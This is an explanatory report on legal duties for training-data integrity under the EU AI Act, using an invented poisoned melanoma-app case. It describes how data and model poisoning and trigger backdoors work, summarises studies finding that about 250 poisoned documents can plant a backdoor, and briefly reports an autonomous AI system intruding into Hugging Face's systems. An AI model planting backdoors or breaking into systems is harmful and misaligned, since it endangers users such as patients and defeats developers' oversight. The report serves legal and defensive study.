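# Legal and regulatory duties for training data integrity in AI systems

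## How can someone else's data change what an AI system does, and why is that a legal problem?

Training data are the examples an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from. Developers rarely write all of them. They copy text and pictures from public web pages, buy collections from data companies, pay contractors to attach labels, and record how users react to a product. Anyone who alters the examples along the way can change what the finished model does, and this may harm someone who has never dealt with the tamperer, the data company or the developer.

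Training data has integrity if nobody has altered it, added to it or removed anything from it without authority or with intent to mislead. Some laws require companies to protect that integrity, and others determine who pays when the protection fails. Understanding these laws requires a rough idea of how training works, because the legal questions are difficult mainly for technical reasons. A very small amount of bad data can change a model, and the change can stay hidden.

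### How a model learns

An AI program might classify photographs of moles as either harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It does this with a long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software feeds a picture into the formula, compares the answer with the label a person gave that picture, and adjusts each parameter slightly to bring the answer closer to the label. It repeats this many thousands of times with other pictures. The parameters come to reflect whatever patterns connect the pictures to the labels, without anyone writing a rule about ragged borders or uneven colour. The procedure cannot distinguish false labels from true ones.

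Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the right answer is the token that actually follows. This stage, called pretraining, uses enormous amounts of public text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task, and often on feedback, such as people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Training data includes the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples and the feedback.

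Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data, such as by adding fabricated records or deleting genuine ones, so that the trained model misbehaves. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) separates attacks that reduce a model's general performance from targeted attacks, which aim at an output the attacker has chosen. A targeted attack often creates a backdoor, which means the model behaves normally unless the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a mark in a photograph.

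In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a trained model, or with a pre-trained component that others build on, rather than with the training data. A user might never notice the difference, but it can affect who is blamed, because the company that had custody of the model is often not the one that had custody of the data.

### Where bad data gets in

Web pages are the most exposed source, since anybody can publish one. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examined ten popular datasets, all far too large to check by hand, and described two ways to insert chosen material into such collections. The first works because publishers release many datasets only as lists of web addresses, so whoever later controls an address controls what the developer downloads from it. The second exploits the timing of the snapshots that dataset builders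 take of sites such as Wikipedia. A later survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, at about $60. Carlini's team knew of no real attack of this kind at the time, and it contributed integrity checks to the most popular downloading tool.

An attacker does not need to own a page to put text on it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied the comment boxes under articles. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many developers train, and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. Rather than post anything live, they inserted comments into stored copies and ran the copies through text extraction and quality filters like those developers use. Extraction kept 71.9%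 of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplied together, these figures suggest that inserted comments would survive on about 0.13% of all pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a modern open training collection, which is 0.067%. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they did not offer a similar route because their content does not reach the crawler's plain text.

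Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tried something similar by hand. She invented a skin condition called bixonimania and described it in blog posts and preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review. One preprint stated that it was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots still suggested the condition after ruling out more likely ones, as she recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her test cannot distinguish what the models learned in training from what they found on the live web, so it is better evidence of weak filtering than of poisoning in the strict sense.

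A developer who buys a dataset instead of taking data from the open web trusts the seller and everyone it employs. A data supplier is anyone who collects, labels, sells or publishes data that another party trains on. Many suppliers use outside contractors for labelling, and someone could alter the data through any contractor's account. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of pretraining poisoning to date, says that an attacker could infiltrate contractors, but that researchers know less about how practical this is than about poisoning through the web.

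An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can download it, alter it and pass it on. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned such a model in an hour for less than $100, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026). A company that fine-tunes a poisoned model may inherit the fault even if its own data is clean.

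User feedback is useful because strangers provide it, but that also leaves it open to abuse. In experiments, as Souly and colleagues note, researchers have planted backdoors by corrupting the preference judgements that developers use in fine-tuning. An employee with permission to edit the dataset has no defences to get past, and a malicious edit can look like routine work. An honest company's ability to deal with these threats depends heavily on provenance, the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they changed.

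### How little is enough

Souly and colleagues work at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They tested earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If that is right, larger models are harder to attack, because developers train them on more text and no one could realistically plant 0.1% of a very large collection.

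The team trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They gave each size about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations in all. They ran each combination three times from different random starting points, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The team deliberately chose a harmless behaviour to plant, which was writing gibberish in response to the trigger.

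To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 is enough to indicate noticeably degraded writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, or roughly 420,000 of 260 billion tokens. Their share of the smallest model's data was about twenty times larger, at 0.0035%, yet the attack worked no better on that model. Within this range, the attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data.

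The same held for fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was more harmful. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had very little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard tests as a model trained without poisoned data, so ordinary testing can miss a backdoor.

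The experiments do not show that 250 web pages can corrupt a commercial chatbot. The largest model tested, with 13 billion parameters, is small compared with today's leading models. Anthropic, in its own summary of the work, leaves open whether the number of documents needed stays constant for much larger models or for more damaging behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The team also did not give its pretrained models the safety training that a real product would receive. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Most attackers would also find it harder to get any document into a particular developer's dataset than to write 250 of them.

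At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the training data would take comments on about 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rival companies, for example Citroën or Renault, and the models picked up the preference. Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, then removed much of it. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones less than 15%. This is mildly reassuring about slanted opinions from comment sections, but it is not much of a guide to backdoors, which Graf's team did not plant in these models, or to poisoned data that enters during fine-tuning, when less training remains to remove its effect.

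### Break-ins at data companies

Since 2023, outsiders have broken into businesses that hold training data. Two of the larger intrusions of 2026 show how close outsiders can get to that data, though neither was proven to involve poisoning.

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services, and the code stole passwords and keys from the companies that installed it. Mercor confirmed that it was among thousands of victims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion gang then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor over fears for its training methods, according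 to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor also faces at least seven class actions, which the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) describes as privacy and labour claims about the contractors' personal information. All of this concerns data the intruders may have read or copied, and nobody has reported that they changed a label or that any customer's model behaved differently afterwards.

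In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets. The dataset exploited flaws in the software that processes uploads, so that the company's own machines ran the intruder's code. This was not data poisoning, because no model learned anything from the dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications that the site hosts). The security firm Elastic, citing a later timeline from Hugging Face, says that the only customer content the intruder accessed was solutions to cybersecurity challenges in five datasets. The intruder was an autonomous AI system, and OpenAI disclosed within days that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026).

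The public record of these two incidents includes stolen data and a hijacked server, but no demonstrated change in any model's behaviour. It is debatable how reassuring this is, because a backdoor leaves everyday behaviour intact, so a company can't rule one out just because it sees nothing unusual in its models.

### An invented case: the missed melanoma

No real court case supplies all the facts needed to compare the various laws, so an invented one has to do.

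A data supplier sells a set of 100,000 skin images, which contractors label through online accounts. An attacker uses one contractor's account to change the labels on 500 melanoma pictures to "harmless". Each of those pictures shows a small blue sticker beside the mole, and no other melanoma picture in the set does. A developer buys the set and trains a model on it. An app maker builds the model into a medical app, and a clinic uses the app to decide which patients need to see a dermatologist. When a patient comes in with a melanoma, the nurse happens to put a blue sticker next to it for scale before photographing it. The app classifies the photograph as "harmless", the clinic sends the patient home, and by the time another doctor finds the cancer, it has spread.

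The poisoned share is 500 out of 100,000, or 0.5%. How can so few pictures prevail over the other 99,500? They do not have to, because none of the others contradicts them. Unmarked melanomas teach the model to recognise melanoma, and every picture with a sticker, cancerous or not, carries the label "harmless". The easiest way to satisfy both sets of labels is to treat the sticker as a sign that all is well. (Whether 500 pictures would be enough for a given image model is something one would have to test. The case assumes that they are, and the figure of 250 documents, which comes from language models, does not settle it.)

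Suppose the developer is reasonably careful and sets aside 10,000 of the images for testing. About 50 of them will be relabelled melanomas. If an untampered model would classify 95% of the test images correctly, getting all 50 wrong would lower the poisoned model's accuracy to no lower than 94.5%. Chance alone moves the result of a test that size by about 0.4 points in either direction. In practice the developer would not see even the half-point drop, because the test images come from the same tampered set. When the model classifies a relabelled melanoma as harmless, its answer matches the false label, and the software counts it as correct.

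Average accuracy is the wrong measure for detecting this attack. If 5,000 of the 100,000 images show melanoma, the attacker has relabelled a tenth of the melanoma images, and the share of melanomas that the model catches on correctly labelled pictures could drop by as much as ten points. A developer who had an independent doctor relabel the test images and reported the melanoma detection rate separately would have had a fair chance of noticing the drop, compared with almost no chance for one who relied on the overall score.

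Theory gives only limited support to the idea that clean data dilutes poisoned data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines how much worse a model performs on clean material as the poisoned share of its training data, ε, grows. The paper proves that if the quantity minimised in training changes smoothly with ε, and the clean model sits at a proper optimum, the damage generally grows in proportion to ε². At a poisoned share of 0.5%, ε² is 0.000025, so average performance would barely change. In the language models trained for the paper, however, the damage fitted a different power of ε, which varied with model size and length of training. The experiments also measured only overall quality, and a model can maintain that while failing every time its input contains a trigger.

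### Before the harm and after it

The attacker is plainly to blame for the patient's injury, but the police may never identify the attacker, or may find someone abroad with no money. Attention then turns to the businesses in between, each of which knew only part of what had happened. The supplier ran the labelling accounts but never saw the model. The developer tested the model without knowing who had labelled what. The app maker received a finished component, and the clinic saw only the answer it produced.

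Some laws apply to such businesses before anyone is hurt. A legislature can require the makers of certain products to check their data, keep records or secure their systems, and a regulator enforces the requirement, for example by demanding documents, imposing a fine or ordering a product off the market. The regulator could act against a developer that skipped a compulsory check even if a doctor at the clinic had overruled the app and caught the melanoma in time.

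A liability case begins when an injured patient, or the patient's family, sues for compensation, and the court must decide whether the defendant is responsible for the loss. The court's conclusion can differ from a regulator's, because a company can break a regulatory duty without hurting anybody, and a patient can be harmed by a product whose maker passed every inspection.

What the patient must prove then depends on whether the law requires carelessness. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To win in negligence, the patient must show what a careful developer would have done with 100,000 bought labels. Such a developer might have had a second doctor review a sample, asked the supplier who had access to the accounts, or checked melanoma detection separately from overall accuracy. The patient must also show that the missing precaution would have made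 a difference, which is far from obvious when only one label in 200 is bad. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless, so the developer's diligence does not in itself defeat the claim. The patient must still prove what the rule requires instead, usually that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. Here, that means tracing one wrong answer back to 500 labels that somebody changed before the developer bought the data.

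## What does the EU AI Act require of those who make high-risk systems?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU law that deals most directly with poisoned training data. It regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places few or no requirements on most systems. High-risk systems fall between these two groups, and their makers must meet a long list of requirements before selling them, including one on the quality of training data and another on attacks on that data.

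Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

### Which systems are high-risk?

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in fields such as education, employment, credit, policing and border control. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. A system on the list may fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical step. Its maker must then write down the reasons and register the system.

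An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the product safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Union's amending regulation tightened the definition of a safety component. The component's purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or its failure must endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency is not a safety component.

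The melanoma app is itself the product, so its classification does not depend on that definition. The app is high-risk because the EU's Medical Devices Regulation treats software that supplies information for diagnosis as a medical device and, as a rule, requires a notified body (an independent inspection organisation approved by a national authority) to assess it before sale.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Here that is the app maker, which did not train the model and has never seen the 100,000 images. The developer that trained the model sold only a component. Article 25(4) therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the app maker needs to comply. Under the 2026 amendments, authorities will be able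 to fine companies that fail to do so. The rule exempts anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. An app maker that downloads a free skin-image model therefore has the same duties, but no right under Article 25(4) to information or help from the model's author.

### Does a rule about data quality cover sabotage?

Article 10 applies to the data that providers use to train a model, to tune the training process and to test the result. Its second paragraph requires "data governance and management practices" that suit the system's purpose, and lists what the practices must cover.

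The list begins with design choices, how the data were collected, and where they came from. For the melanoma app, the provider must find out which hospitals or websites the photographs came from and how the supplier obtained them. Next comes preparation, including labelling and cleaning, so the provider needs to know who labelled the pictures and who could change a label later. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measure, such as whether "harmless" means that a laboratory examined the mole or that a contractor looked at a photograph. Then it must assess whether it has enough suitable data, look for biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against any it finds. Last, it must identify gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance, such as a missing record of who edited the labels, and work out how to deal with them.

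The third paragraph requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties. Under the fourth paragraph, the provider must take account of the setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires.

Article 10 covers a good deal of sabotage, although it does not mention attacks and its drafters evidently had honest mistakes and bias in mind. A melanoma labelled "harmless" is an error whatever the motive of the person who entered the label. Recital 67 (recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law without binding anyone) expressly extends the standard to labels. It also allows providers to use outside firms that verify, among other things, "data set integrity". Article 10 is also relevant when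 someone deletes genuine records, because this makes the data less complete.

How much checking does "to the best extent possible" require? Suppose the app maker has dermatologists recheck 600 images chosen at random. If 500 of the 100,000 labels have been altered, the sample has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If contractors also mislabel 1% of images by mistake, the sample will contain about six honest errors and three malicious ones. A reviewer who was only measuring quality would report an error rate of 1.5%, correct the nine labels and perhaps accept the set, while one who suspected an attack would look for what the errors had in common and might notice the blue stickers, or find that three of the changes came from one account.

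Some poisoned data contain no errors. The attacker could have left every label alone and added correctly labelled photographs of harmless moles with blue stickers beside them. A model might then learn to treat a sticker as a sign that a mole is harmless. A search for false labels would find nothing, so the case would depend on the rules about statistical properties and setting. An app maker that had watched nurses use stickers for scale would have good reason to check whether stickers appeared equally often beside harmless and cancerous moles.

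Article 10 requires providers to look for bad data, which will expose some tampering, but it does not require them to consider who might want to tamper with the data or to secure the accounts an attacker would use.

### The rule about attacks

Article 15(5), which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance "by exploiting system vulnerabilities". The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including data poisoning and model poisoning. Model poisoning here means manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, so the rule also covers a company that fine-tunes somebody else's backdoored model.

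To prevent an attack in the melanoma case, the app maker could require a second login step from labellers and a second person's approval for any change from "melanoma" to "harmless". To detect one, it could compare the changes made through different accounts and test the model on pictures from an unrelated source. It could respond by warning clinics and suspending the app, and resolve the problem by restoring the labels and retraining the model. To control the damage from a trigger that nobody had found, the app could refuse to classify any photograph with a foreign object in it.

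The Act requires these measures "where appropriate". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read this as requiring the provider to assess each component separately, including the training data, the pre-trained parts and the model. The provider can conclude that a measure is unnecessary for a component only after assessing that component. An app maker whose model depends on labels from strangers would find it hard to justify having no measures against poisoning.

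Nolte and colleagues also criticise Article 15 for separating robustness from cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 covers robustness, meaning resistance to accidental errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, meaning resistance to deliberate attacks. The EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act uses one concept for both, so the definitions don't match, even though a certificate under that Act can count as proof of compliance with Article 15. The division is also awkward in practice. If a contractor mislabels a melanoma, the wrong label is a robustness problem if it was a mistake and a cybersecurity problem if it was deliberate, but the app maker often can't tell which it was.

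The choice of paragraph could affect how much the law requires. Under paragraph 4, systems must be "as resilient as possible", whereas under paragraph 5 they need only be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues conclude that the duty concerning accidents, in paragraph 4, is somewhat stricter, and suggest that this is because providers have more control over their own errors than over attackers. That reasoning is weaker for data poisoning than for most attacks, since whoever runs the labelling decides who may edit the data and whether anyone reviews the changes. One could also read paragraph 5 as the stricter duty, because its wording doesn't let a provider argue that more resilience was impossible. The difference is probably small in practice, since both duties are subject to the general standard in Article 15(1), an "appropriate level", which depends on the system's purpose and the state of the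 art.

A more serious difference is that paragraph 4 calls for technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. EU data protection law and the NIS 2 Directive on cybersecurity require both. Several of the best defences against a rogue labeller are organisational, such as vetting contractors, separating those who label from those who approve, and keeping a contractual right to inspect the supplier. Nolte and colleagues think the omission matters less because deployers, the professional users of a system, must take organisational measures of their own. Those measures do little against data poisoning, because the model has already learned from the false labels by the time a clinic installs the app.

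Technical standards may close some of the gap. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting one on cybersecurity for high-risk AI. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers "organizational and technical solutions", but its list of organisational controls is in an annex of recommendations, so a company could follow the standard without adopting them.

Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act also lets providers choose how they measure accuracy. For the poisoned melanoma model, this choice determines whether the declared figures show the attack, because it barely changes overall accuracy but can clearly change the melanoma detection rate. A provider must declare its accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but nothing in Article 15 itself requires the app maker to include the melanoma detection rate.

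### Insiders and misleading web pages

Two phrases in Article 15(5) leave room for argument about whether it covers some common forms of poisoning.

The first is "unauthorised third parties", and the Act defines neither "unauthorised" nor "third party". An outsider who stole the contractor's password would have had no authority. If the contractor changed the labels personally, the answer depends on what the authority must cover. The supplier had given the contractor permission to open the pictures and edit the labels. If permission to use the account is enough, the app maker could argue that Article 15(5) did not require protection against this person. But nobody had authorised false labels, so the contractor was unauthorised if the particular act needed permission.

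It makes more sense to focus on what the attacker did than on whether they had authorised access. The part of Article 15(5) that mentions data poisoning refers to attacks that try to manipulate the training data, and does not distinguish between them by how the attacker gained access. Recital 76, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, refers to "malicious third parties", which fits the contractor well. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard defines an attack to include any attempt to alter an asset, whether or not the access was authorised. However, neither a recital nor a standard can override the article. A company facing a fine would also argue that the legislature deliberately chose "unauthorised" for the binding text.

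The contractor, two contracts away from the app maker, is clearly a third party, but a saboteur on the app maker's own staff is harder to describe that way. Article 15(5) may not cover the saboteur at all, in which case the regulator would have to rely on Article 10 and on the internal procedures that Article 17 requires. A sensible provider should guard against both people regardless, because defences that work only against people without a password offer little protection.

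The other phrase is "exploiting system vulnerabilities", which raises the question of whether Almira Osmanovic Thunström exploited one when she published preprints about an imaginary skin condition, since she broke no law and bypassed no safeguard. Nolte and colleagues propose that a weakness is specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with rules written by people. A program that follows fixed medical rules does not add a new disease to its output because of a preprint, but a model that learns from web text may. On that test, learning from unvetted text is an AI-specific vulnerability, whether or not the publication was lawful.

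Taken that far, the idea covers too much, because every company that writes web pages in the hope that chatbots will recommend its products would be exploiting a vulnerability. A workable limit is that Article 15(5) concerns attempts to alter a system's behaviour. A sincere but mistaken blogger makes no such attempt, so the provider's duty to filter out the blog comes from Article 10 and the robustness rule. Someone who buys an expired web address to feed false pictures to whoever downloads a dataset clearly does make one, even though the purchase is legal. The weakness in that case is an ordinary technical one that a check on the downloaded files would expose. Thunström falls between the two. She wanted to see whether chatbots would repeat her invention but meant no harm, so the recital's word "malicious" does not fit her, though the article's word "unauthorised" might.

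These readings determine only what the provider had to guard against. Article 15 places no duties on the labeller or the author of a web page, so neither is liable under it.

### Records, monitoring and fines

Several other articles support the rules on data and attacks, mostly by making the provider plan ahead and keep evidence.

Article 9 requires the provider to maintain a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, so a provider would struggle to argue that data poisoning is unforeseeable.

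Article 11 requires technical documentation before the product goes on sale, and Annex IV sets out its contents. These include the provenance of the training data, how the provider obtained and selected them, the labelling and cleaning procedures, any pre-trained components from other companies, signed test reports and the cybersecurity measures. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The app maker is most likely to have trouble documenting provenance, since only the supplier knows which account changed which label.

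Article 17 requires providers to run a quality management system with written procedures, including procedures for acquiring, labelling, storing and filtering data. This partly makes up for the lack of organisational measures in Article 15(5). Providers may scale the system to the size of their organisation, as long as they maintain the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires.

For a medical device, the notified body examines these matters as part of its usual assessment. Annex VII of the Act entitles it to full access to the training and test data where its task requires this. If the data fail to meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the model before applying again. This is probably the strongest check in the scheme, because an outsider can examine the data while there is still time to fix the model. But an inspector who samples labels faces the same difficulty as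 the dermatologists with their nine errors.

Once the app is on the market, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse information about how it performs. Clinics would need some way to report melanomas that the app had missed, and the app maker would need to look for a pattern in the photographs. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's health, no later than 15 days after learning of them, or ten days if someone has died. For medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, so the app maker would report a missed melanoma to the authorities under the medical device rules instead. If the app maker discovered the false labels before the app had harmed anyone, it would have no serious incident to report, but Article 20 would still require it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the app and to tell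 the clinics.

A provider that breaches Article 10 or 15 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and since the 2026 amendments for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the limit is whichever figure is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000. Giving the authorities misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The Act leaves penalties for failures of monitoring and incident reporting to each member state. A successful attack does not in itself prove a breach. Whether a breach helps an injured patient in court is a separate matter.

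### Dates, standards and guidance

The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk through product law, including the melanoma app. The EU's amending regulation does not settle which date applies to a system that qualifies both ways, though it requires such a system to follow the product law's assessment procedure.

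Older systems are largely exempt from the new requirements. If the app maker lawfully sells the first copy before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same app without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Apps intended for public authorities, which could include a public hospital, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A model trained on poisoned images in 2027 could therefore stay in use at private clinics for years without anyone having to check its data under Article 10. It is unclear whether retraining the model on corrected labels would count as a significant design change.

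The Commission may narrow these duties for some products before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt rules specifying where existing product laws already give equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Medical devices are among the products that could qualify. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission will write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

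Terms such as "appropriate" will get much of their practical meaning from harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. The standards are years late. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC announced that they could skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation went well, and defer comments to the next version.

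The shortcut did not work for EN 18286, the standard on quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough approval in the consultation that closed in January 2026. The formal vote that followed closed on 11 June, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). On 19 October the Commission announced that it had cited the standard, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. Providers now have a recognised way to comply with Article 17.

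The standards that matter most for poisoning are further behind. The cybersecurity draft was open for comment until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in the German standards institute's catalogue. The draft has separate sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, a matching set for model poisoning, and a section on testing for resistance to poisoning. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. Both the cybersecurity draft and a draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026.

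A separate standard for dataset quality, prEN 18284, is planned. DIN's project description, *Artificial Intelligence*, mentions metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, but not tampering. The cybersecurity draft does not replace the requirements on data governance. A maliciously changed label concerns both dataset quality and cybersecurity, and there is some risk that each group of drafters will leave the difficult part to the other. Neither text creates a presumption of compliance until the standards bodies have finished it and the Commission has cited it.

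Outsiders have had trouble following the development of AI standards. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Commission must also publish guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which would be the natural place to explain "unauthorised" and "where appropriate", but the Act sets no deadline for them. Guidance on combining the Act with product law is due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring by 2 September 2027. For some other products, a system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act will be able to count as meeting those of Article 15. The melanoma app's provider can't use this option because that law excludes medical devices.

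### What the app maker would have to do and show

If the app maker first sells the app after 2 August 2028, and the Commission has not by then limited how these articles apply to medical devices, the maker's main tasks would be as follows.

| What the app maker has to do | What it has to show |
|---|---|
| Agree with the developer on access to the model, the data and their history (Article 25) | A written agreement, and the records it produced |
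| Find out where the images came from, who labelled them and who could edit the labels (Article 10) | A description of the data's origin and labelling, with any gaps and how the app maker dealt with them |
| Look for errors, bias and odd patterns, such as stickers that appear beside only one diagnosis (Article 10) | Results from a sample that independent doctors relabelled |
| Treat poisoning of the data or of a pre-trained component as a foreseeable risk (Article 9) | A risk analysis, with reasons for accepting whatever risk remains |
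| Adopt measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning (Article 15) | A description of each measure, test results, and a reason for any measure it left out |
| Set up procedures for buying, labelling, storing and filtering data (Article 17) | A quality management system, for which EN 18286 is the recognised model |
| Put the app through the medical device assessment | Complete technical documentation (Article 11), and access to the training and test data where the notified body needs it |
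| Follow the app's performance in clinics, and correct or withdraw it if something is wrong (Articles 72 and 20) | A monitoring plan, records of missed melanomas, and incident reports under the medical device rules |

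## What must makers of general-purpose models do, and who is responsible once someone modifies one?

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Large language models are the best-known kind, and many of them now handle pictures as well as text. A company that wants to sort photographs of moles can fine-tune such a model instead of training its own. Its product then inherits whatever the model learned from material that neither the company nor the model's maker wrote.

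The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The chapter has no counterpart to Article 10, the rule on data quality for high-risk systems. It requires developers to describe their training data but does not expressly require the data to be accurate or free of tampering. Developers of the most powerful models must also protect them against attack, but it is debatable whether that duty covers poisoned training data.

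According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, the largest model Souly and colleagues trained from scratch took about 2 × 10²² FLOP (6 × 13 billion × 260 billion), a fifth of the Commission's threshold. The best evidence on poisoned pretraining data therefore comes from models trained with too little compute to fall under these rules.

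### What developers must disclose about their data

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The amended text is on the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

Annex XI requires the technical documentation to describe the data's type and provenance, the methods of curation (such as cleaning and filtering), the number of data points and their main characteristics. The provider must also explain how it obtained and selected the data, what it did to detect unsuitable sources, and how it looked for bias. A source that an attacker controls is plainly unsuitable, so a provider that checks downloaded files for unexpected changes should describe that check here. But the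 annex only requires providers to describe what they did. A provider that never looked for poisoning could say so or leave the subject out, and its documentation would still be complete.

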